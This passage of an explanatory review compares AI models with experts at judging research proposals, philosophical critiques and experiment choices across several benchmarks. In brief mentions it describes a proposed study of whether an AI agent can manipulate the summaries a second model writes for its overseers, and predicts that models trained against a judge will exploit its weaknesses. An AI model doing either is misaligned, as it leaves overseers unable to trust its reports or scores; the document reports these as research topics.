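A more serious worry is that the team left out ratings for another 24 questions because agreement on them was much lower. These ratings came from four of the ten researchers and covered proposals generated from published papers. Baig and colleagues take the low agreement as a sign of poor data, but it could equally mean that the method works less well on other proposals. The team also used the agreement rates to check its choice of filters, which may have made the 77% somewhat higher than it would be in a fresh sample.

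The test is also smaller than its 92 pairs suggest. In the scores used to make the labels, six of the fifty proposals got a 1 and eight got a 4 or 5. Two proposals can differ by two points only if at least one of them got one of these scores, so nearly all the comparisons involve at least one of about fourteen proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels. A model could gain or lose several points because it happened to share this researcher's preferences or dislike a few particular proposals.

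### How well models predicted the choices

The team tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. Each model received the researchers' instructions and two proposals, and estimated the probability that a given researcher had preferred the first. Fable 5 did best, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the strongest models on other tests, scored 51% and 48%.

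With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Even if all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average, which is what Fable 5 scored.

Fable 5's score probably isn't pure luck, because it rose with reasoning effort, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest. When the model scored one proposal at a time, accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. Both results come from the same 92 pairs, though, so they aren't independent.

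Some of the models' errors can be traced to the order in which the two proposals appeared. Swapping the order changed the average model's stated probabilities by between a few and 25 percentage points. The team averaged over both orders, but models that were more sensitive to order still tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.46).

Models also gave too much weight to how well proposals answered their questions, which the instructions had told raters to disregard. This was the main basis for 42% of the models' justifications when both proposals answered the same question, and 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the 18 same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. Fable 5 went from 31% to 47%, still no better than guessing. A funder who wanted an answer to a particular question might reasonably prefer the models'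 approach, so this was partly a failure to follow instructions.

In a further analysis, five models judged which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. Their judgements of importance correlated at 0.56 to 0.83 with their own preferences, but at only 0.07 to 0.23 with the researchers'. Their judgements of novelty correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences and hardly at all with their own. The models could apparently identify something the researchers valued, but gave it little weight in their own preferences.

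Showing models examples of past ratings had mixed effects. Kimi K3 improved from 59% to 66% when given both examples and instructions, while Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. Models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, which is a poor substitute for judging whether a project is worth doing.

Baig and colleagues conclude that models are worse than researchers at judging proposals. The comparison isn't quite fair because the 77% comes from researchers who had talked with a colleague, whereas each model worked alone. Before discussion, when confident researchers saw a two-point gap between proposals for different questions, they agreed with outsiders only 59% of the time. Fable 5 matched the labels for 69% of the different-question pairs when it could see the questions. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, so they don't show that the model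 is better than a researcher reading alone, but they make it hard to say that it is worse.

The scores are also out of date, because several stronger models have appeared since July 2026. Other tests give some idea of how these newer models judge research. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, propose and rank small experiments. The models' first choices matched the AI auditors' top choice more often than random picks would, but Kanke couldn't show that they did better than taking the experiment each model had written first. In political economy, Hall and Myers (2026) report in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Where an experiment produces a score, researchers can also judge choices by their results,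 as *TasteVal* (2026) does.

### Two AI proposals in a real selection round

In December 2025, before collecting the ratings, the team entered two AI-written proposals in the first selection round for Anthropic's fellowship programme. These were the team's favourites from 40 proposals written by an earlier system, with the format adjusted. The selectors didn't know that any of the 74 entries were AI-written, and none of them noticed.

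The proposal that came last was about changing the format of a model's written reasoning so that it better reflects how the model reaches its answers. The other came 37th, in the middle of the ranking, and would have tested whether an AI agent can manipulate the summaries that a second model writes for its overseers.

Baig and colleagues acknowledge that two proposals are only anecdotal evidence. They believe that a person who picks the best of many AI proposals can find some that reviewers with up to 30 minutes would consider comparable to human work. They attribute this partly to the models' ability and partly to the limits of quick review. They also ran a larger comparison, without discussion or confidence ratings, in which human and AI proposals each won about half the time. The raters agreed with one another only about half the time, so the comparison could easily have missed a real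 difference.

### Delphi and IDEA

In the Delphi method for combining expert judgements, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, experts answer a question separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. They normally stay anonymous so that nobody defers to a famous colleague. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) adds a conversation. Experts make private estimates, discuss why they differ, and make second private estimates, which a coordinator averages.

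Baig and colleagues use a procedure close to IDEA, but they keep one confident researcher's preference and discard the less certain ones instead of averaging the revised scores. This suits a benchmark, which needs only some clear pairs, but a funder has to decide about every proposal, including those on which nobody is confident.

Researchers often use Delphi and IDEA to estimate quantities that can later be measured, so they can check whether a second estimate is closer to the truth than the first. They can't do this for a preference between two proposals that nobody has carried out, or for experts' ratings of philosophical arguments. Discussion also doesn't reliably bring separate groups closer to agreement. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites a study of medical research grants which found that panel discussion did not make the reviews more reliable.

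### When two committees review the same papers

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested its reviewing by giving a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Members of each committee could talk among themselves but not with the other committee, as with the two pairs of safety researchers. The papers describe finished research, so the reviewers had more information than a 280-word proposal provides.

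In 2014 the two committees made different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, and each would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) splits the variance in reviewers' scores into 1.28 for quality on which reviewers agree, 0.24 for how harsh each reviewer is, and 1.27 for individual opinion. Individual opinion therefore accounts for about half of the variance that remains after differences in harshness are removed.

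With a reliability of 0.5 for one reviewer, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.75 for the average of three. The two committees' average scores correlated at only 0.55. This gap would be expected if reviewers adjusted their scores after talking within their committee, because members would then agree more with each other than with equally qualified outsiders. If so, the 2014 data show why it makes sense to check agreement with people who weren't part of the discussion.

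*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the larger 2021 experiment, in which the committees reached different decisions on 23% of 882 papers. Their average scores correlated at 0.575 in the first reviews and 0.586 after the authors had replied and the reviewers had discussed the papers. Much as in TASTE, but in a far larger sample, discussion alone hardly improved agreement with people who took no part in it.

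The NeurIPS committees agreed on 77% of papers, the same rate as for the 92 pairs of proposals, but more agreement would be expected by chance between the committees. Because each committee rejected most papers, chance alone would have produced 65% agreement, so kappa is about 0.34. For the pairs of proposals, chance would produce 50% agreement, so kappa is about 0.54. The conference also had to decide on every paper, including many borderline ones. When Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting disagreements in which a committee had marked its decision as one that could go either way, the disagreement rate fell from 23% to 16%. This works much like the confidence filter, which also leaves borderline cases undecided.

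The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the shared papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A research group choosing the best two or three proposals from a hundred faces the same difficulty.

### Whether the preferred proposals are better

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared its review scores with citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which was not significant. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at spotting strong ones. Citations are a rough measure of influence, and correlations are harder to find within a narrow range, such as among papers that have already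 passed review. Even so, reviewers' enthusiasm for a paper they accept is weak evidence of how much it will matter, though they may well be right when they agree that a paper is bad.

No such follow-up exists for the safety proposals, and the researchers' agreement may partly reflect a shared background. All ten came from two organisations, the fellowship programme MATS and the research centre Constellation. They were told to judge as mentors in Anthropic's programme would. Their instructions also referred newcomers to Anthropic's research blog and included a published paper from the field as an example of a top score. The proposals had also passed a filter that favoured those similar to ones from the same programme. A model that scored 90% would have learned what this community likes, and if the community underrates some line of research, the labels contain that mistake.

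Carrying out both proposals in each of just ten pairs would mean twenty projects, each taking two people four months, or about thirteen person-years of work. A smaller first step would be to test the empirical expectations behind the largest group of disagreements. If two researchers rank a proposal differently because only one of them expects a technique to generalise, a small experiment might show which of them to believe before anyone commits to the whole project.

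## Expert ratings of arguments on conceptual questions

Small experiments can settle some disagreements between researchers, but not whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory or whether people have free will. For conceptual questions like these, Cooper and colleagues had experts rate arguments instead of conclusions. Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), contains texts that defend a position, critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of the critiques. Researchers can test an AI system by having it rate the same critiques and comparing its scores with the experts'.

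The approach assumes that people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree on how good an argument is, especially if they know what has already come up in the debate. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. Bob objects that people's intuitions about the trolley problem depend on more than the consequences, and that the theory runs into trouble when the amount of good is infinite. Both objections are sensible, but if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases, the second is nearly irrelevant, whatever anyone thinks of utilitarianism. Cooper and colleagues point out that few big debates in philosophy have ended, yet both sides often accept that certain arguments are important.

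### Seven scores for each critique

Raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1:

- **Centrality:** how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** how much of what the critique says is true.
- **Clarity:** how precisely a careful reader can work out what it is arguing.
- **Dead weight:** how much of the text adds nothing to the argument.
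- **Single issue:** whether it sticks to one point.
- **Overall:** how good the critique is, starting from centrality times strength and adjusting for insight, errors and padding.

Centrality and strength have a numerical meaning. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z, which follows from either, therefore has a 75% chance. Refuting X would lower the chance of Z by a third, to 50%, so a critique of X has a centrality of one third. If the critique only halves the chance of X, its strength is 0.5. The product of the two, about 0.17, is the proportion by which the critique lowers the chance of Z, from 75% to 62.5%.

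The product of an attack's strength and the centrality of the claim it targets is often clearer than either factor alone. For example, a critic might say that approval voting fails an essential criterion, when it does fail the criterion but the criterion doesn't matter. One rater could call this a weak attack on a central claim, and another a strong attack on a minor one. Raters therefore compare only the products and don't try to settle such differences.

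### An "ought" from an "is"

One position in the dataset claims to bridge the gap between "is" and "ought", that is, to derive a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises. It runs as follows:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The objection in critique 1 is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who thinks Bertie should stay single can accept it. The objection in critique 3 is to the second premise. For the argument to work, that premise has to imply that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. Three experts gave critique 3 overall scores of 0.95 to 1 and gave critique 1 very low scores. Claude Opus 4, a 2025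 model, rated critique 1 as excellent.

| Score for critique 1 | Cooper | Oesterheld | Nguyen | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Overall | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

(All four gave it 1 for clarity and single issue and 0 for dead weight.)

Opus 4 correctly identified the first premise as describing a belief, but still classified the premise as moral because the belief contained an "ought". Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without much reasoning.

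To measure the distance between two sets of ratings, they use a weighted loss:

loss = 0.5 × |difference in overall| + 0.2 × |difference in centrality × strength| + 0.1 × |difference in clarity| + 0.1 × |difference in correctness| + 0.05 × |difference in dead weight| + 0.05 × |difference in single issue|

The loss ranges from 0, for identical ratings, to 1. Opus 4's ratings of critique 1 have a loss of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73 against Cooper's, compared with 0.02 for Oesterheld's and 0.045 for Nguyen's. When the human score for clarity is below 0.5, the formula uses only the clarity and overall scores, weighted equally, because the other scores mean little if the rater can't understand the critique.

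### How closely the experts agreed

To test how much the ratings depend on the rater, the team used 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23. The raters then discussed their ratings for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were instructed to change a score only for reasons related to the argument, not just because others disagreed.

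| Ratings | Average loss against the average final rating |
|---|---|
| Individual experts before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual experts after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

These figures are too favorable to the experts because each expert's own final score is part of the average. With four raters, someone's distance from the average is three quarters of their distance from the average of the other three, and with six raters the fraction is five sixths. Correcting for this would raise the figures after discussion by between a fifth and a third, to at most about 0.09, which is still not much more than half of GPT-5's loss.

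A harder problem is that no outsiders rated the same critiques. In the TASTE study, discussion did not bring researchers closer to colleagues who hadn't heard it, and the same could be true here. Some of the improvement probably didn't require discussion. Cooper rechecked most of her own ratings before the meetings, and this alone lowered her loss from 0.123 to 0.077. She could see AI judges' verdicts while rechecking, but felt they helped much less than the second reading. Her first ratings may also have been further off because she made many of them under earlier versions of the rubric.

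Cooper and colleagues also compared other experts' ratings with Cooper's first ratings, so that no expert was scored against an average that included their own rating. On 209 critiques, Oesterheld's loss was 0.139 and GPT-5's was 0.208. On smaller sets, Nguyen's loss was 0.151 to GPT-5's 0.211, and Kastner's was 0.159 to GPT-5's 0.204. So the experts were closer to one another than the best model of 2025 was to them, but the gap was smaller than the test with discussion suggests.

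### What the discussion could not settle

Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the text or different views of how detailed a critique must be to count as a refutation. Discussion reduced the vast majority of them to a gap of 0.3 or less between any two raters.

In one case, raters closely agreed on the strength of a critique although they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was true. This is possible because they estimate how much the critique should lower the confidence of an imagined reader who found the position convincing and knew of no objections, rather than judging the conclusion itself. A committed utilitarian can give the trolley objection a high score and still believe that other arguments outweigh it. Appeals to authority don't count, so pointing out that most philosophers reject a view has a strength of 0.

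Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters still found each other's readings of the text implausible. Another was about a critique of the position that poverty doesn't make people unfree, because only active interference by others can do that. According to the critique, it is odd to say that someone whose government removed their legs at birth is unfree to walk, but that someone born without legs isn't. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it 0.70 to 0.78. They disagreed about how compelling the comparison was, and further argument was unlikely to change that.

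The third position was that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because raters disagreed about whether anyone who held the position would already have considered this obvious objection.

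Raters also have to take sides on the conclusion to score some critiques. For example, if a position depends entirely on the existence of God and a critique argues that God doesn't exist, raters can't score the critique's strength without a view on whether God exists. Cooper and colleagues found that this caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation, but they accept that other raters might have given a different result.

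### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The team later combined LMCA with two other tests to form an index (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). A score of 0 on the index corresponds to random guessing. By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions.

| Part | Weight | What it measures | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Agreement with experts' ratings of critiques | 85 |
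| ACCoRD | 20% | Logical consistency of a model's stated beliefs and preferences | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Correct answers to questions in decision theory | about 100 |

The LMCA ceiling is below 100 because the experts' ratings contain noise that even a perfect judge couldn't predict. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that the LMCA score used for this purpose is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Unlike the weighted loss, this score doesn't penalise a model for rating every critique 0.2 too high.

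ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) needs no expert opinion about the answers. It uses rules that any coherent set of beliefs must satisfy, such as

P(A) ≥ P(A and B).

Suppose a model puts the chance that fish feel pain at 60%, and a second copy puts the chance that both fish feel pain and angling is wrong at 70%. At least one of these answers must be mistaken, even though nobody knows the true probabilities. Someone who relied on the model could end up with a different view of angling depending on how they asked. The team used AI to generate nearly 14,000 such checks but counts only the 567 that people have approved. Consistent answers don't prove good judgement, since a model could pass this check by answering 50% to both questions without any reasoning.

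DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) covers situations in which someone's decision reveals how a predictor or a copy of them has behaved. The best known is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take just a closed box or also take an open box containing $1,000. A very accurate predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or both.

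A test with an answer key has to avoid that dispute, so the index uses only the 407 questions that Epoch AI says have objectively correct answers. Another 130 questions measure a model's attitudes. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples of both kinds from a set of Newcomb-like questions. One asks whether Alice should buy a sleep mask before playing a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. This tests reasoning, because some players would take both boxes if they saw the million, so the predictor would leave one empty, and these players do better if they can't look. A question about attitudes asks whether a player should cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does than if both do.

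Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, also used LMCA and DTBench to look for side effects after training models to avoid risks with money and other resources.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index on 10 August 2026, 73.6 (margin of error 2.1). Even with full marks on the other two parts, a model would need at least 56 on LMCA to reach that total. Stronger models have come out since August, so the best score is probably higher now. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start levelling off around August 2027. DTBench has little room left to distinguish the best models, since Claude Fable 5 already answered 98% of its questions correctly.

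A high score on the index may not carry over to other kinds of judgement, since Opus 5 did no better than guessing in the TASTE study. Deciding whether an objection refutes a given text requires much less knowledge of a field than deciding which project is worth four months of work.

### One main rater

Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. The dataset has 2,140 ratings in total, so at most 679 critiques have a second rater, and the "experts' average" for more than half of the critiques is one person's opinion. A model could therefore gain points by learning Cooper's habits, such as how much credit she gives to a vague critique that points in the right direction.

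The checks by other raters show that her scores aren't merely personal, but those raters are hardly independent of her. The four who rated all 52 test critiques built the dataset together, and one of the positions is a blog post by Oesterheld. This could matter for ratings like those of the Aunt Dahlia argument, where all three experts gave critique 3 full marks for strength. A defender of the argument could reply that the second premise doesn't by itself imply that anyone ought to do anything, since it would also be true if Aunt Dahlia had no moral beliefs and was just never wrong about horses. The experts may well have a good answer, but a panel of philosophers from other traditions might not have been unanimous.

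Raters' standards can also change over time. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) reports a study by Meng, Liu, Ye and Guan that followed 16 philosophers for three years. As the philosophers got to know AI better, they increasingly recognised its formal competence but distinguished this more sharply from what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have learned to notice a real weakness, or they may have raised their standards because AI had met the old ones. A written rubric makes the second change less likely because it fixes in advance what earns a high score.

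### Critiques that are recognisably written by AI

The raters couldn't see who had written a critique, but Cooper and colleagues say it was often obvious. AI-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the team wrote are almost always strong. So the raters sometimes scored their own work or a colleague's, and a model could do fairly well by recognising the style.

Suppose, to take an invented example, that half the critiques are AI-written with an average rating of 0.2, and half are human-written with an average of 0.4. Ratings within each half have a standard deviation of 0.3. A model that could only tell AI-written critiques from human-written ones would have a correlation of 0.32 with the ratings, or an LMCA score of 32. Comparing critiques of the same position would reduce this problem but not remove it, and many positions have only one critique or only bad ones.

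Style can also mislead a model in the other direction. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model. On one set of critiques that the expert had scored 0.1 or lower, Qwen gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the AI-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones. Fluent, confident prose may have raised Qwen's scores. But the team had used AI judges to help choose which AI-written critiques to include, and had deliberately added some that those judges overrated, so the set probably contains more critiques that AI judges overrate than a random sample would.

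After training on fewer than 350 expert-rated critiques, Qwen gave none of these weak critiques such a high score. It also got better at ranking new critiques, closing about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much better judge. The improvement remained when the team reworded the critiques, so Qwen hadn't simply memorised phrases. It could still have relied on superficial features that survive rewording, such as how specific a critique sounds.

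### From judging arguments to helping someone think

A person thinking through a question needs an AI system that can judge arguments, come up with objections, choose the ones that matter to that person and explain them well. The index measures only the judging. LMCA could also test how well models write critiques, by having a second model rate each new critique using the rubric and some rated examples. Cooper and colleagues say the second model's ratings are fairly accurate, and they hope to add such a test.

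A trained judge could reward a model for writing better arguments. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* leaves this for future work and predicts that models will exploit the judge's weaknesses. The grader that Goel and colleagues used for research plans had one such weakness, as it didn't penalise unnecessary detail.

An essay contest tests the writing more directly. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a competition for AI-written philosophy that the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell set up to gauge AI's abilities in a way other philosophers can see for themselves. A good essay shows that an AI system can make an argument, but not that reading it improves a reader's reasoning.

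The rubric wasn't designed to measure that either. Raters must score an objection as if they had never heard it, so the trolley problem can get a high score as a critique of utilitarianism even though a philosophy student would learn nothing from it. That rule is sensible for comparing critiques, but usefulness depends on what the person already knows. A mediocre critique that raises something new may help the student more. The student may also benefit from hearing how to repair their position, but raters score only how much a critique damages it.

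*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a system Clay is developing with Caleb Ontiveros to help with real decisions. Pensatura records the premises of each argument, how they support the conclusion and what objections they face, so that later inquiries can build on the record. A high LMCA score would be a good sign for the models inside such a system, since a record full of bad objections would be of little use. Decision-makers could still misunderstand the record, or trust its conclusion without reading the objections.

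A randomised trial could test for this even if nobody knows the right answers. Researchers could ask people to write down and defend a view on a conceptual question, with a random half of them working with an AI system. Everyone would then state and answer the best objection to their own view without help, and experts who didn't know who had used the AI system would grade the answers. The grades would still be opinions, but about the person's reasoning instead of the AI system's.

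## Research decisions scored by the results of experiments

Decisions about experiments are easier to check than an expert's score for an objection to utilitarianism, which no later event can show to be right or wrong. If two researchers get the same problem and equipment, anyone can compare how far each gets.

Research taste is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. *TastyBench*, a December 2025 post by Parv Mahajan and colleagues, divides it into strategic taste (choosing problems) and tactical taste (designing experiments and interpreting their results). *TasteVal*, by Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research, tests tactical taste.

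### Separating judgement from coding

An AI system can fail at research because it picks poor experiments or because it writes faulty code. Jaffe and Sherburn separate these causes by splitting the work between two roles. The Researcher, either the model under test or a human expert, describes experiments in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. It isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model, and it isn't allowed to interpret results or suggest next steps. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder marks the experiment as failed instead of filling the gap. Because every Researcher uses the same Coder, differences in results should come mainly from the choice and interpretation of experiments.

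Each attempt has 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, within an overall limit of 120 hours. Only time when the chip is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so thinking does not use them up. After each experiment that produces something to score, the Researcher sees its score on validation data, a set of examples for checking progress. The final result is the score on separate test data, which the Researcher never sees.

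### From a first experiment to a score

The eight tasks are secret so that solutions don't end up in models' training data. They include choosing training text, training language models and defending models against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn did publish one unused task, which is to choose the training text for a small language model.

The pool contains about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) from raw web pages, including news articles, cookie notices and spam, in nine languages. The Researcher selects 500 million tokens and decides their order. The score is the trained model's average prediction error on clean text, so lower is better. Every language counts equally, although the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu.

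In the published example, the Researcher starts with a simple selection to compare later ones against. It gives each language about 55.5 million tokens, with no filtering, which means repeating the Zulu pages more than four times and the Basque pages about one and a half times. The Coder builds the selection, trains the model with the default settings and reports the error for each language.

The next step depends on the Researcher's taste. Spam may be hurting every language, or the repetition may be hurting Zulu. Testing fixes for both problems at once would save computing time, but the Researcher then couldn't tell which fix had helped.

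Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deliberately weak submission has an error of 5.0 and the best expert gets this down to 4.0 by the end of the 40 hours. A model reaches 4.0 after 20 hours and finishes at 3.5. Its two scores are

compute multiplier = 40 / 20 = 2

performance multiplier = (5.0 − 3.5) / (5.0 − 4.0) = 1.5.

The compute multiplier measures how much less computing the model needed to match the expert, and the performance multiplier measures how much better its final result was. If the model's final error had matched the expert's error after 10 hours, its compute multiplier would have been 10/40, or 0.25.

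Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times per task and combined the compute multipliers with a geometric mean, so that being twice as efficient on one task and half as efficient on another cancels out. Comparing a model directly with the expert gives it no extra credit for exceeding the expert's final score, so they compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and converted the results into expert units.

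### Models against 24 experts

The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours first, and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. Comparing the best human attempt with a model's average favours the humans.

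| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Best expert attempt | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5's compute multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 very likely beat the experts' standard, but the size of its lead is uncertain because the multipliers vary greatly between tasks. The intervals for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra include 1. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

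Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, but its final results were only 14% better. This is possible because progress usually slows during an attempt. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on small gains, a model that ends up slightly ahead may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier.

The trends differ in the same way. Since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before. The performance multiplier has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. The compute trend is relevant to how much computing AI judgement can save, and the performance trend to how good the results are.

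Separating the Researcher from the Coder doesn't seem to have held models back. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs, its compute multiplier was 0.80, about the same as with the split. The transcripts show one weakness in the models' judgement. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely than the strongest experts to mistake luck for progress. Those experts measured how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation.

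Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that their tasks are unusually easy to check. Scoring typically takes under ten minutes, and Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per attempt. A psychologist whose studies take five months gets about two results a year, and so has far fewer chances to recover from a bad choice. The experts worked without AI, so the test compares models with people but doesn't measure how much better people do with a model's help.

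### Predicting which idea will win

Even at 40 hours of computing per attempt, a laboratory would need thousands of hours to test hundreds of ideas. Predicting the results takes less computing. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model, and asked which had won on more benchmarks. The papers already contained the experimental results, so the answers were available immediately.

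The team trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. On 1,585 pairs that each included a newer idea, it was right 77% of the time, compared with about 52% without the training. A prediction counted as correct only if it stayed the same when the two ideas swapped places. Flipping a coin for each order would score 25% under this rule, so the untrained model's score may reflect more predictive ability than 52% suggests.

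Twenty-five experts also made predictions for 45 of the pairs. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs, and the trained system was right for 29. With so few pairs, the difference could be chance. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if all five had flipped coins. Wen and colleagues compare the 75% to the agreement among conference reviewers.

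Published results can also mislead. Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the older ones they compare it with, and they rarely publish ideas that fail. A model might therefore learn to recognise which idea a paper is promoting. The team found no sign of the simplest version of this bias, since the system did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also made little difference.

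Unpublished results provide a better test. Wen and colleagues evaluated their system on 33 comparisons drawn from ideas that researchers had each spent about a hundred hours carrying out for the Stanford team. The system was right on 21, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Each comparison was between a new idea and an existing method. Wen and colleagues don't report how often the existing method won, so always picking it might have worked just as well.

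*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training much smaller models on the same kind of question, using results from public leaderboards. Jaffe and Sherburn tested models on a harder version, predicting an experiment's exact score from its description and the earlier results in the same attempt. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from guessing that the score wouldn't change and the minimum set by random variation. Predictions this rough can help researchers decide what to try first, but researchers still need to run the experiments.

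### Citations as a measure of taste

An idea can do well on every benchmark and still be unimportant. Some researchers measure importance by counting how often later papers cite the work. Citations take much longer to arrive than an experimental score, and some influential papers go almost unnoticed for years.

*TastyBench* covers 38 papers from early 2024 about using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. Mahajan and colleagues ranked the papers by how quickly they gained citations in their first 15 months, then had models rank them from short summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly. Gemini's ranking correlated with the citation ranking at only 0.525 even when it had the full introductions and methods sections, which often hint at the results.

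Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period to predict which paper in each pair had more citations, using only titles and abstracts. Their best model was right 82.7% of the time, and 83.1% on papers published after its training data ended. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% on the first test without special training.

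The two results may be compatible. Tong and colleagues used pairs of papers with clearly different citation counts, whereas the 38 *TastyBench* papers were all on one narrow subject and all had at least 20 citations, which makes ranking them much harder.

A paper can also collect more citations than a better one because it comes from a well-known group or covers a popular topic. Tong and colleagues therefore tested pairs linked to the same researcher and pairs on similar topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the models must have learned more than which researchers and topics are popular.

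That doesn't make it a measure of scientific value. The best model also predicted which of two papers got more attention online, with 86% accuracy. Tong and colleagues see this as a sign that the model learned something general about good research, but it could equally have learned which papers get noticed.

The team then used a smaller version of the citation predictor to train a model to propose research ideas. Three AI judges preferred its ideas to those of the untrained model 81.5% of the time, but nobody carried out any of the ideas. The Stanford team found that proposals can look better than they turn out to be, and training on citations can also reward a model for proposing fashionable ideas.

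The main score in *IdeaTaste* has a similar weakness. It measures how closely a model's proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, match what researchers in the same fields published in 2026, so a good idea that nobody else had would count as a miss. Models anticipated broad directions much better than specific approaches. Both kinds of measure also leave out failed projects that never became papers, so they can't show whether a model would have warned against them.

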